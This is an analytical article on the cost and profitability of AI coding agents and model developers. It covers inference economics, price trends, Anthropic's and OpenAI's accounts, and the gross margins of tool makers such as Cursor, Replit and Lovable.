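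How many tokens a server can produce depends mostly on batching, which means working on many customers' requests at once. To generate one more token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, which is an enormous amount of data for a large model. Doing this for a single customer would waste most of the chips' time. With a hundred customers in the batch, one pass through the parameters yields a hundred tokens.

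Batch size is limited because each customer waits a little longer in a bigger batch and the server must hold every customer's history in memory. An agent with a long history takes up room that several short chats could have used. Providers charge for both speed and memory. Fable 5.2's fast mode runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, and memory use would explain OpenAI's surcharge on very long requests.

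Output costs more than input because a model can process a long prompt in parallel but has to write its answer one token at a time. For the models in these examples, output costs five times as much per token as input.

The cost of a task also depends on utilisation, the share of capacity in use. A provider has to pay for enough machines to cover its busiest hour, even when demand is low. Business customers work in office hours, and Ramp's data showed that their token use drops sharply at weekends. Providers try to fill the gaps by offering discounts to customers who can wait. Anthropic takes 50% off jobs it can process in its own time, and OpenAI has begun to offer 30% off work it can finish within two hours and 40% off work it can finish within eight, according to TrustList. Providers would not offer these discounts if their machines were always full, but the discounts don't show what an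 idle machine costs.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, published an unusually detailed account of its costs for one day in late February 2025. It used an average of about 227 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the day's computing cost $87,072. The servers processed 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of them from the cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. The average cost across all input and output tokens was about 11 cents per million.

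If DeepSeek had charged the list price of its R1 model for all of the day's usage, its revenue would have been $562,027, more than six times the cost. The company acknowledged that its real revenue was much lower because it charged less for another model, gave night-time discounts and let people use its app and website for free. The cost figure left out research, training and staff.

DeepSeek used 278 servers at its busiest and moved spare ones to research and training at night, so this calculation includes only the cost of servers that were answering customers. If it had needed to pay for all 278 servers all day with no other use for them, the cost would have been 23% higher. A company without its own research to run on spare servers would find that extra cost harder to avoid. The figures are nearly two years old, and leading companies now use different chips and models, so they don't show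 what a token costs Anthropic or OpenAI today.

### Cheaper tokens and bigger bills

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen rapidly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, measured how fast it became cheaper to match leading models' scores on six tests. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. For other scores, the factor ranged from 9 to 900.

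Epoch's data run from April 2023 to March 2025, and the fastest price falls came in the last year of that period, so Epoch was unsure whether they would continue. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026), an essay from December, cites Epoch's page for a lower figure, a fall of about 13-fold a year. That is still far faster than prices fall for almost anything else in the economy.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds a much slower decline. The price of economy models halves every 1.10 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years, or falls of about 47% and 36% a year. The two results are compatible because Epoch measures what it costs today to match a particular old model, while Du tracks the price of a class of models that keep getting better. A customer who always buys the current mid-range model sees prices fall at Du's rate and also gets a better model over time.

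Programmers mostly want the better model. Few would now choose an agent only as capable as GPT-4, however cheap, because it would fail at most of what they ask. A better model can also work for longer, which brings back the quadratic growth in cost.

Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's top model in mid-2025, cost $15 per million input tokens, $75 for output and $1.50 for cache reads. With caching, the 50-step task would have cost $8.71 on Opus 4, against $2.65 on Fable 5.2. But if the programmer now trusts the agent with a 200-step job, that job costs $16.06 on Fable 5.2, nearly twice the old bill, even though tokens are much cheaper. The customer may be delighted that the agent is doing four times as much, but the budget is still harder to defend.

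Some of the fall in price is also an artefact of how providers count tokens. Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onward can split the same text into up to 35% more tokens than earlier models did. If the full 35% applied to the 50-step task, it would cost $3.57 on Fable 5.2 instead of $2.65. By contrast, OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its newest models need fewer output tokens on demanding tasks.

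The prices customers pay have fallen quickly too. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, the average price of a million tokens from closed models fell from $1.21 in January 2026 to $0.52 in October, according to Nicolas. The average for open-weight models fell from $0.28 to $0.084. Both averages are far below the list price of input for a leading model, probably in large part because so many of the tokens are cache reads. The 50-step task, for example, averages 76 cents per million tokens on Fable 5.2, although every other kind of token costs at least $8 per million. Yet the number of tokens passing through OpenRouter rose by 37% in October alone.

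### Using cheaper models for the easy parts

Much of an agent's work is routine, such as searching for a file, running a test or renaming a variable, and a smaller model could do it nearly as well as the best one. Model routing means sending each part of a task to the cheapest model that can handle it.

Cognition's Devin Fusion uses leading models to plan and review and cheaper ones to carry out the plan. On FrontierCode 1.1 it scored 63.2 at $1.43 per task, while Fable 5.1 on its own scored 63.6 at $2.68, so Devin Fusion cost 47% less for a score 0.4 points lower. Cognition designed the test and sells the product, so it is not neutral, but the result is plausible. Franzen describes the reverse arrangement, in which a cheaper model does the work and calls Fable only when it gets stuck.

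Routing a task to a cheaper model partway through saves less than you would expect from list prices, because the new model cannot use the old model's cache. Suppose the harness switches after 50 steps to Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose input and output prices are a quarter of Fable 5.2's. Sonnet must first process the whole history uncached, which costs about 30 cents. Each later step saves 2.7 cents on new text and output, so the switch pays for itself only after about 11 steps. Rereading the history is no cheaper, since cache reads cost $0.20 per million tokens on both models.

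A model with lower token prices can cost more per task if it takes more steps. The 50-step task costs $1.16 on Sonnet 5.5. If Sonnet needs 100 steps to do what Fable does in 50, the task costs $3.28, which is more than it costs on Fable. A similar effect may explain why Opus 5 cost more than Fable 5.1 in Cognition's test. Opus 5 used about 50% more cached tokens, and each one cost twice as much.

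It is better to give the small model a separate job with a short prompt and take back only a summary. Bai and colleagues found that agents spent about 30% of their steps exploring the code, which is 15 steps in the 50-step example. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, could do that exploring for about 14 cents. Fable's remaining 35 steps would cost $1.80, for a total of $1.94, or 27% less than before. The saving comes partly from Haiku's lower price and partly from Fable not having to reread files that turned out not to matter.

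Specialised models can cut the cost further, because a model that only finds files or predicts the next line of code can be much smaller than one that has to do everything. But someone has to pay to train it first, which makes sense only for a company with enough users to spread the expense over.

Harnesses can also avoid repeating work. *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) describes a system that stores the plan from a finished task and adapts it for similar tasks. The system cut costs by about 50% on average across five sets of tasks, mainly in finance, document analysis, mathematics and general research. None of them was a coding test, and the method depends on new tasks resembling old ones, which is more likely in customer service than in a large, changing codebase.

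The cheapest way to reduce the cost of a task may be to write a clearer request. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) compared several ways of specifying the same coding tasks and found that careful specification substantially lowered token use on some of them. If the request names the file that contains the bug, the agent doesn't need to open ten others to find it, and the model doesn't have to reread those files at each later step.

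## Do model developers earn more than it costs to run their models?

Anthropic earns several times as much from its customers as it spends on answering their requests. In the first half of 2026 it had $16.3 billion of revenue, about 80% of it from businesses that pay by use, and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. It still made an operating loss because it spent much more on staff, sales and developing new models.

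The evidence comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26, with accounts up to the end of June, and from its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which added the third quarter a week later. Rijo notes that the interim 2026 accounts are unaudited, but investors were satisfied with them. On November 18, Anthropic (2026) announced a sale of 980 million shares at $83, raising about $81 billion. It sold more shares than planned, at a price above its range.

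### The margin on serving customers

Subtracting the $2.4 billion cost of revenue from $16.3 billion in revenue leaves a gross profit of $13.9 billion, a gross margin of about 85%. Palazzolo gives the same margin in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. At that average margin, the 50-step coding task that costs a customer $2.65 on Claude Fable 5.2 would cost Anthropic about 39 cents to run, though margins probably differ between models and between customers.

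A year earlier, Anthropic barely covered its serving costs. Kahn reports that cost of revenue rose 135%, so it must have been about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue for that half was only $1.16 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is a gross margin of roughly 12%. Revenue then rose 14-fold, while the cost of serving customers rose less than 2.5-fold.

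Several things could explain such a jump. Anthropic may have made each token much cheaper to produce. A larger company can also keep its machines busier, and customers have moved towards long agent tasks, in which most of the input comes from the cache and needs little processing. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

Anthropic's accounts show that, contrary to a common suspicion about AI companies, it does not sell subscriptions below cost overall, at least by the company's own definition of cost. Subscriptions brought in about $3.2 billion in the half-year. Even if subscribers had caused all $2.4 billion of the cost of revenue, and metered customers none of it, subscriptions would still have had a gross margin of 25%. Some heavy users presumably cost the company more than they pay.

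### What the cost of revenue leaves out

The cost of revenue excludes computing for research and training, and press reports conflict on how much that costs. Kahn says Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in the half-year on computing and infrastructure for developing future models. EconoTimes gives $8.945 billion as the total for computing and infrastructure, including the part that serves customers. Sacra's figures lead to the same total, since $18.808 billion for nine months less $9.863 billion for the third quarter is $8.945 billion. The $9.7 billion is more than this total, so it can't all be computing.

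The most likely explanation is that $9.7 billion was Anthropic's entire research and development expense, including researchers' pay. This would fit the rest of the accounts, because operating expenses came to about $17.0 billion. Subtracting $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research would leave $4.9 billion for selling, administration and everything else.

The total is therefore the safer starting point. Subtracting $2.4 billion from $8.945 billion leaves about $6.5 billion of computing that wasn't used to serve paying customers. The true amount is a little higher if the cost of revenue also includes other expenses, such as support staff.

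| First half of 2026 | $ billion | Per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.29 | 100 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.40 | 15 |
| **Gross profit** | 13.89 | 85 |
| Other computing | 6.55 | 40 |
| **Left after all computing** | 7.34 | 45 |
| Staff, selling and everything else | 8.03 | 49 |
| **Operating result** | –0.69 | –4 |

Some of the $6.5 billion may have been spent serving people who use Claude for free. A company can book free use as a marketing expense, on the grounds that it attracts paying customers, and its gross margin is then higher than if it counted free use as a cost of delivering the product. Kahn describes the $2.4 billion as the cost of tokens served to customers, which could mean only paying customers.

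The margin on all use, free and paid, would be about 75% if free use took a quarter of the other computing, and 45% if it took all of it. Taking all of it would leave nothing for training, but Anthropic trained several models in that period, so the real figure is probably much closer to 85% than to 45%.

Cost of revenue also excludes the fees that cloud companies keep when they resell Claude, because Anthropic records them as a selling expense. If the clouds kept 16% of these sales, as in 2025, and the sales made up 48% of revenue, the fees came to about $1.3 billion in the half-year. Anthropic can't make these sales without paying the fees, and counting them as a cost of delivery would lower its gross margin to about 77%.

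### What is left after all computing

Anthropic publishes its own version of this second measure, called compute efficiency. It divides revenue by all spending on computing and infrastructure, including research, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The table inverts this ratio to show the computing cost of each dollar of revenue. The totals come from Sacra, EconoTimes and Tully, and the figures for quarters they don't list are calculated by subtraction.

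| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | All computing ($ billion) | Computing per $1 of revenue | Operating result ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | $1.48 | Loss |
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | about 3.0 | about $1.47 | Loss |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | $0.72 | –1.67 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | $0.48 | +0.97 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | $0.58 | –0.57 |

At the end of 2025, Anthropic's computing bill was about one and a half times its revenue. By the second quarter of 2026, it was less than half its revenue. Research computing doesn't rise automatically when customers buy more, so it becomes a smaller share of revenue when sales grow fast.

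Anthropic's computing costs rose by 32 cents for each dollar of revenue it added between the first and second quarters, but by 80 cents for each dollar it added in the third. The company blames the higher rate mainly on the $5.0 billion of expensive computing it rented under short-term contracts.

Anthropic's explanation would account for the whole increase if short-term capacity costs about 50% more than the same machines on a long contract, and if the second quarter included little short-term renting. The $5.0 billion would then include a premium of about $1.7 billion, and without it the computing cost of each dollar would have been 48 cents, the same as in the second quarter. With a premium of 20%, the cost would still have been 53 cents, and something else would have to explain the rest of the increase.

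The amount left after computing costs also rose, from $6.0 billion to $7.1 billion. A falling ratio matters less for a company growing this fast, but it would matter a great deal if growth stopped while the contracts continued.

### Operating profit, with and without the awkward parts

Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter (Williams, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, 2026). It was the company's only profitable quarter of the last seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion, on revenue of $33.2 billion and expenses of $34.5 billion.

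Without the $2.0 billion charge for matching donations, the third quarter would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, instead of a loss. The charge is a real cost, but it has nothing to do with whether customers pay enough for Claude.

Anthropic prefers a third figure, its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out non-cash donations and the shares it gives to staff. This margin was 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third, according to Sacra. Leaving out donations is reasonable, but leaving out shares is harder to accept, since Anthropic would have to pay its staff more cash without them, and issuing them leaves existing owners with a smaller stake. In the third quarter the adjustments added about $3.1 billion to operating profit, of which only $2.0 billion was for donations.

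Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls Anthropic profitable because its operations generated $3.9 billion in net cash in the first half. Tully subtracts the $482 million spent on equipment to get free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. Cash from operations had reached $6.6 billion by the end of September.

Cash flow depends less on accounting choices than profit does, and these figures are good. But like the adjusted margin, they leave out the expense of paying staff in shares, which uses no cash. They also depend on Anthropic renting nearly all its computers. Jay Goldberg, a Seaport Research analyst quoted by MarketWatch, expects its efficient use of capital to "be tested in coming quarters" as it takes more direct control of its machines. If Anthropic buys chips, it will pay for them at once but spread the cost over several years in its profit figures, so its cash flow could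 turn negative even if its profits improved.

By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so since 2021 it has spent only about $10 billion more than its customers paid. PitchBook's statement in June that the company had "deployed" $126.8 billion of capital without generating any free cash flow over its lifetime now looks misleading. Investors had provided about that much, but Anthropic hadn't spent most of it.

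### Why outsiders expected a lower margin

Before October, nobody outside the company had a reliable figure. Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, told Lauricella that gross margin was the number to watch in the filing. Patience thought the filing would reset expectations but didn't know in which direction.

The most detailed earlier estimate came from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies chips and data centres. According to a memo from Galileo Research, SemiAnalysis estimated that the gross margin on Anthropic's inference rose from 38% to more than 70% as the company's run rate grew from $9 billion to $44 billion, roughly between the end of 2025 and May 2026. The memo is anonymous and secondhand, so it may leave out some detail.

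SemiAnalysis correctly estimated that the margin was rising, but its estimates were too low. A margin that started the year near 38% and passed 70% in the spring could hardly average 85% over the first half, even with 71% of the revenue coming in the second quarter.

Different definitions could account for the gap. Moving the cloud companies' fees into the cost of revenue lowers the 85% margin to about 77%. Adding a quarter of the other computing costs, as a guess at the cost of free use, lowers it to about 67%. An analyst who saw only Anthropic's total computing bill, and couldn't separate research from service, would have calculated 45%. None of these figures is a mistake, but only the 85% isolates the cost of serving one more paying customer.

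Gross margins can be a misleading way to compare AI companies, because one reporting 85% and another reporting 50% may have the same costs.

### OpenAI's 2025 accounts

OpenAI's latest full accounts are much worse than Anthropic's. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion, its costs as $34 billion and its operating loss as $20.92 billion. OpenAI spent about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. OpenAI did not publish these figures. Ed Zitron, a writer and critic of the AI industry, obtained the audited statement, and the *Financial Times* verified his report.

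Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. That is roughly $1.25 for each dollar of OpenAI's revenue, although some of the money may have been for things other than computing. OpenAI also used other suppliers.

Comparing OpenAI's 2025 loss with Anthropic's 2026 results would be unfair, because Anthropic did no better in 2025. It spent about $1.60 on computing per dollar of revenue that year, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was spending 48 cents. OpenAI may also have improved in 2026, and a year-old loss is weak evidence about a business that changes this quickly.

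There is still reason to expect lower margins at OpenAI, because only a small share of ChatGPT's users pay for it. Free use is a minor cost for Anthropic but could be one of OpenAI's largest, and a gross margin that left it out would be a poor measure of OpenAI's profitability.

OpenAI now expects to list its shares next year, according to Parekh. It will have to publish its accounts before then, so anyone will be able to compare the two companies over the same months.

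### What a seller of open-weight models can earn

The Chinese developer DeepSeek, the best-documented seller of open-weight models, published its computing costs for one day in February 2025. If it had charged full list prices that day, its margin before research and training costs would have been 84.5%, almost the same as Anthropic's actual margin.

DeepSeek really collected much less than the list prices imply, but 16% of that theoretical revenue would have been enough to cover its computing.

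Such a margin is much harder for an open-weight developer to keep, because anyone with the hardware can run its model and sell access to it. Sacra mentions Fireworks, an American company that offers Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Fireworks did not pay to train Kimi K3, so it can charge little more than its computing costs and still make money. Moonshot has to compete with that price and also pay for its next model.

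In October 2026, the average price of open-weight models on the OpenRouter marketplace was 8.4 cents per million tokens, which is less than DeepSeek's average cost of 11 cents in early 2025. Serving costs have surely fallen since then, but they would need to have fallen more than eightfold in under two years, to about 1.3 cents, for a seller at the October price to match DeepSeek's theoretical margin. The comparison is rough because the average price depends on how many of the tokens come from a cache.

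### Is training a running cost or an investment?

US accounting rules require companies to count most research spending as an expense in the period when they spend it. Anthropic's operating result for the third quarter therefore includes the full cost of work on models it hadn't yet released. People who regard training as an investment think this makes a sound business look weak, because a developer pays for a model once and can then sell its output millions of times.

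A hypothetical developer trains one model a year. Each model costs four times as much to train as the one before and earns a gross profit of three times its training cost in the following year. In the fourth year, the company stops increasing its spending.

| Year | Gross profit from last year's model ($ billion) | Cost of training the next model ($ billion) | Result ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
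| 1 | 0 | 1 | –1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | –1 |
| 3 | 12 | 16 | –4 |
| 4 | 48 | 16 | +32 |

Every model is very successful, but the company loses money three years in a row, and loses more in the third year than in the first. An investor who looked only at the annual results would have sold just before the company made a large profit.

Anthropic's accounts lend this some support. It spent $6.5 billion on research computing in the first half of 2026 and had an operating loss of $693 million. But customers may have been paying for models developed in the previous half-year, when all of Anthropic's computing, including research, cost about $5.1 billion. If we count the earlier period's research computing instead, the loss becomes a profit of at least $0.7 billion.

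Galileo Research goes further and excludes training costs altogether. It concludes from leaked financial documents, reported by the *Wall Street Journal*, that Anthropic and OpenAI would both be close to an operating profit without them. This now looks too cautious for Anthropic, which would have made about $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026 without its $6.5 billion of other computing. For OpenAI, the conclusion looks too optimistic, at least for 2025. For it to hold, about $21 billion of the company's $34 billion in costs would have to be training, which is more than it paid Microsoft in total. That is possible only if training includes a great deal of researchers' pay or computing from other suppliers.

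People who call training a running cost argue that the fourth year in the table may never come, because the developer can stop increasing its spending only if customers stay when rivals release something better. Sacra describes companies that use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new releases change which is better at a task. If customers behave like that, a model earns well for only a few months and the developer has to keep paying for the next one, which makes training a running cost.

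The third quarter of 2026 is the best evidence for this view. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply, and Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to its models: users disliked several versions of Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He thinks a seasonal lull and customers' objections to how Fable retains their data may also have contributed. He infers from the prospectus that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. If he is right, the company can't plan on cutting its research budget.

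Developers also release models often. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. The gap between releases understates how long the investment lasts, because a new version may reuse much of the old one's training. But the investment still doesn't seem to last as long as one in a factory that runs for twenty years.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Treating training as an investment moves the cost to a later year, which improves the figures only while spending is rising. A company that spends $16 billion on training every year has a cost of $16 billion a year, whichever accounting method it uses. The investment view is therefore a good reason to accept a growing developer's losses, but not to leave training out when judging whether the business can last.

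Scale could change the answer. A model costs the same to train whether a thousand companies use it or a million, so a developer whose sales outgrow its research budget becomes profitable without cutting its spending. This happened at Anthropic, where computing other than for paying customers cost about $1.13 per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 40 cents a year later.

It may have stopped happening in the third quarter. If Anthropic still spent 15 cents of each dollar on serving customers, its other computing rose to about 43 cents, or $7.4 billion in three months, a rate of more than $29 billion a year. The leaked documents that Galileo Research cites projected that Anthropic's training costs would peak at around $30 billion a year and that OpenAI's would reach $121 billion in 2028. Unless much of the $7.4 billion went on something other than training, Anthropic's training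 costs have already reached about the level at which they were expected to peak.

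## Can a tool maker that rents its models cover its costs?

Anthropic spends about 15 cents, on average, to produce the tokens it sells for a dollar. A tool maker without a negotiated discount pays the full dollar and has to charge its own customers more than that to make any money. Cursor, the AI code editor, is the best-documented tool maker. In the winter of 2025–26 it spent $1.23 delivering its product for every dollar of revenue. By April 2026 its revenue just covered these delivery costs, which exclude most staff pay.

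### The margin on one customer

For a company that buys tokens and sells a tool, the gross margin on a customer is roughly:

margin = 1 − (tokens used × price paid per token) / price charged

This leaves out servers and support, which usually cost much less than the tokens. The tool maker fully controls only the price it charges. The number of tokens depends mostly on how much work the customer gives the tool.

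The 50-step coding task from earlier uses about 3.5 million tokens and costs $2.65 on Claude Fable 5.2, or 76 cents per million tokens. Suppose a tool maker pays that price and charges $20 a month for a plan, the price of Cursor's Pro plan according to Sacra's company profile, *Cursor*.

A light user who runs two such tasks a month uses 6.9 million tokens, which cost the tool maker $5.30, for a margin of 73.5%. A heavy user who runs three tasks every working day, or 60 a month, uses 208 million tokens, which cost $159, for a margin of −695%.

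A business contract can avoid this. If the company charges $40 per seat, includes $20 worth of tokens, and bills anything beyond that at 20% above cost, the heavy user's employer pays $40 plus $166.80. These terms are invented, but *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* (Dotan, 2025) reported that Cursor's business pricing also combined a seat fee with usage charges.

| Customer | Tasks a month | Token cost | Price charged | Margin |
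|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light user, $20 plan | 2 | $5.30 | $20.00 | 73.5% |
| Heavy user, $20 plan | 60 | $159.00 | $20.00 | −695% |
| Light user, business contract | 2 | $5.30 | $40.00 | 87% |
| Heavy user, business contract | 60 | $159.00 | $206.80 | 23% |

The margin on the business contract can't fall below about 17%, however much the customer uses, because the tool maker charges $1.20 for every extra dollar it spends on tokens. On the $20 plan, the tool maker loses money on anyone who runs more than seven tasks a month.

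A flat plan can still be profitable if enough subscribers use it lightly. Each light user contributes $14.70 and each heavy user loses $139, so the tool maker needs ten light users to cover one heavy user. Its overall margin is just under 4% with ten light users per heavy user, but −23% with seven. A few heavy users joining, or a few light ones leaving, can turn a small profit into a large loss. A flat price adds to this risk because it attracts people who plan to use the tool a lot.

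More expensive flat plans don't necessarily help a tool maker cover its costs. Cursor charges $200 a month for its Ultra plan, ten times the price of Pro, and allows 20 times as much use. If a Pro subscriber who used the whole allowance cost Cursor $20, an Ultra subscriber who did the same would cost it $400.

### Cursor's revenue and margins

Cursor's run rate was $100 million at the end of 2024, according to Sacra's *Cursor Makes AI Surpass Starlink and Launch*. By June 2025 it had reached $500 million. In August, Dotan's sources said Cursor's gross margin was negative overall and varied from week to week. The worst losses came from some individual subscribers who used far more than they paid for, and much of the money went to Anthropic. Business accounts did far better. Dotan compares this with ordinary subscription software, which routinely has gross margins of 70% to 80%.

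Cursor was in no danger of running out of money. It had about $1 billion in cash, around 150 employees, and a monthly cash burn in single digits, presumably millions of dollars. At a run rate of $500 million, it was taking in about $42 million a month, so a burn below $10 million would mean it spent at most a quarter more than it received. Annual subscriptions paid in advance may have made its cash position look better than its margin.

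The run rate passed $1 billion in November 2025. The Information reported a gross margin of −23% for the quarter that ended in January 2026. Revenue that quarter was probably about $300 million, which would put the gross loss at around $70 million.

鲍, in *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a Chinese account of Cursor's rise, puts the company's revenue at about $770 million for the year to January 2026, up from $32 million the year before. The article gives no source for either figure, but the larger one is believable because linear interpolation between the known run rates gives roughly $700 million for the same twelve months.

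Some investors believe that Cursor was one of the two customers that each paid Anthropic about $550 million in 2025. If they are right, a rough estimate is that at least 71 cents of every dollar Cursor took in went to Anthropic. The true share would be higher because Anthropic's figure covers calendar 2025, while Cursor's covers the 12 months through January 2026, and Cursor took in much more that month than in January 2025.

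Then the margin improved quickly. By the spring of 2026 the run rate was $2.7 billion, and The Information reported that gross margin had only recently turned positive. Sacra also reports that Cursor was making a slight gross profit by April, and attributes this to customers using Composer, Cursor's own model, and to the software sending more work to cheaper models. Large business accounts were profitable, but individual accounts still lost money.

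Cursor's token costs per dollar of revenue have probably fallen, because a shift toward business customers is unlikely to explain all of the improvement in its margin. Sacra says that large companies now provide about 60% of revenue. Suppose business accounts have a margin of 30% and individual accounts −40%. With 60% of revenue from businesses, the overall margin is 2%. For the same two margins to produce the earlier −23%, businesses would have to have provided only 24% of revenue. Cursor's business revenue would then have had to grow more than fivefold in about four months, which is hard to believe.

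Sacra estimates that Cursor's run rate was $4 billion in May, while Barchart's *SpaceX to acquire AI coding startup Cursor* gives about $2.6 billion in June. Barchart's figure looks out of date, because Cursor had already passed it by the spring. Cursor could have grown from $2.7 billion to $4 billion in two months at about 22% a month, and it had been growing at least that fast since December.

Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, from June, puts the margin at about −20%, which contradicts Sacra's profile. That figure is probably the one from January, rounded. The Information's report of a recent turn to profit supports the profile, but "slightly positive" is still the latest margin reported with a date.

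### Inference booked as marketing

That small profit also depends on how Cursor classifies its costs. Some startups, including Cursor according to The Information, book part of their inference costs as a marketing expense instead of a cost of revenue. This raises gross margin but doesn't change the total loss.

Here is an invented tool maker that spends $85 on inference for paying customers, $30 on inference for free users and $5 on servers and support, for every $100 of revenue:

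| | All inference in cost of revenue | Free users' inference in marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $100 |
| Cost of revenue | $120 | $90 |
| Gross profit | –$20 | $10 |
| Gross margin | –20% | 10% |
| Marketing, development and other costs | $40 | $70 |
| Operating result | –$60 | –$60 |

A decent argument for the right-hand column is that some of the people who try Cursor's free tier, which includes 2,000 code completions a month, will later pay. The same argument could justify leaving free use of Claude out of Anthropic's cost of revenue.

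The argument for treating inference as promotion is much weaker when the inference goes to people who already pay. The heavy user on the $20 plan costs $159 a month. A company that called $139 of this "promotional usage" would report a gross margin of 0% on that subscriber instead of −695%, but it would still spend the $139 every month until the subscriber left. One reasonable test is whether the cost would stop if the company stopped seeking new customers, which is true of free trials but not of subsidies for existing subscribers.

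When a margin is close to zero, booking even a little inference as marketing can make a loss look like a profit. If Cursor's margin in April was 2%, and it booked five cents of inference per dollar of revenue as marketing, its margin after all inference was −3%. Either way, its margin has improved since January, as long as Cursor used the same method both times. Dividing each tool maker's total inference bill by its revenue is a safer way to compare them, because the result doesn't depend on how they classify inference in their accounts.

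### Cursor's results inside SpaceX

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026 (Cursor, 2026). SpaceX is a public company and must publish accounts every quarter, but it now reports Cursor as part of a much larger business.

SpaceX's first accounts to include Cursor cover July to September. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports revenue of $7.56 billion for the AI segment, up from $2.56 billion in the previous quarter. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue* (2026) divides this into $538 million from advertising and $7.02 billion from what SpaceX calls solutions and infrastructure. SpaceX attributed the growth mainly to new cloud contracts, the purchase of Cursor, and greater use of its chatbot, Grok. Neither article gives a separate figure for Cursor.

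SpaceX owned Cursor for 48 days of the quarter. In that time, Cursor would have brought in roughly $530 million at a run rate of $4 billion, or $790 million at $6 billion, which the company had forecast it would pass by the end of the year. That is 7% to 10% of the segment's revenue, and perhaps a sixth, at most, of the increase since the previous quarter. Nearly all the rest of the increase must have come from renting out computers, so the segment's results don't show whether Cursor makes money.

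The purchase also makes Cursor's margin depend partly on what SpaceX decides to charge it for computing. Cursor can now run its own models on SpaceX's computers. Its margin will look better if SpaceX charges only what the computers cost to run than if it charges what an outside customer would pay, although SpaceX as a whole earns the same either way.

SpaceX can also afford Cursor's losses. A gross margin of −23% on $6 billion of sales would be a loss of about $1.4 billion a year, and Gerut reports capital spending of $19.6 billion for the quarter, or about $1.5 billion a week. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September. Cursor could survive for years without covering its costs, so its survival is little evidence of whether other tool makers can cover theirs.

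### Cognition, Replit and Lovable

The Information reported in *Inside Cognition’s Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* that Cognition, the maker of Devin, was growing fast and burning a lot of cash in the summer of 2026. According to the article, the revenue of Cognition and several similar companies offers some reassurance that startups can do well despite competition from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Two companies that burn cash at the same rate can fare very differently as they grow. Suppose two tool makers each have $100 of revenue and lose $30. One spends $110 on serving customers and $20 on everything else. The other spends $60 on serving customers and $70 on everything else, mostly engineers. If both double their sales without hiring anyone, the first company's loss grows to $40, while the second makes a profit of $10. Growth is a good sign for Cognition only if its costs resemble the second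 company's.

Devin Fusion, the Cognition system that hands routine work to cheaper models, offers some hope that a tool maker that rents its models can cover its costs. At the costs Cognition measured, charging $3 per task would leave a margin of 52% with Devin Fusion and 11% with Claude Fable 5.1 alone, though real customers' tasks may be messier.

Replit and Lovable sell mostly to people who want a working app and may not be programmers. Sacra's *Replit's Usage-Driven Cost Model* cites estimated gross margins of 23% for Replit and 35% for Lovable. The estimates are undated, so they may no longer be accurate.

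| Company | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor (The Information) | Gross margin of −23% | Quarter to January 2026 |
| Cursor (Sacra) | Gross margin slightly above zero | April 2026 |
| Replit (Sacra) | Gross margin of 23% | Undated |
| Lovable (Sacra) | Gross margin of 35% | Undated |
| Cognition (The Information) | Fast growth, high cash burn | Summer 2026 |
| Ordinary subscription software (Dotan) | Gross margin of 70–80% | August 2025 |
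| Anthropic | Gross margin of 85% | First half of 2026 |

Replit also hosts the apps its customers build. Its monthly credits cover the agent, storage, databases and putting a finished app online. Sacra argues that this is why Replit has a lower margin than Lovable, which charges by the number of chats. In its view, the closer a company comes to owning the servers that apps run on, the lower its margin.

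The size of the gap fits this explanation. A company with $100 of revenue and $65 of token costs has a margin of 35%. If it spends another $12 on servers and databases without charging extra for them, its margin falls to 23%. But the estimates are too uncertain to confirm this, and the two companies may pay different amounts for tokens.

Charging for hosting can raise the margin. If the same company charged $24 for the servers that cost it $12, its revenue would be $124 and its margin 38%, higher than before. Selling hosting at a fair markup helps a tool maker whose main product earns very little, while including it free in a monthly plan lowers the margin.

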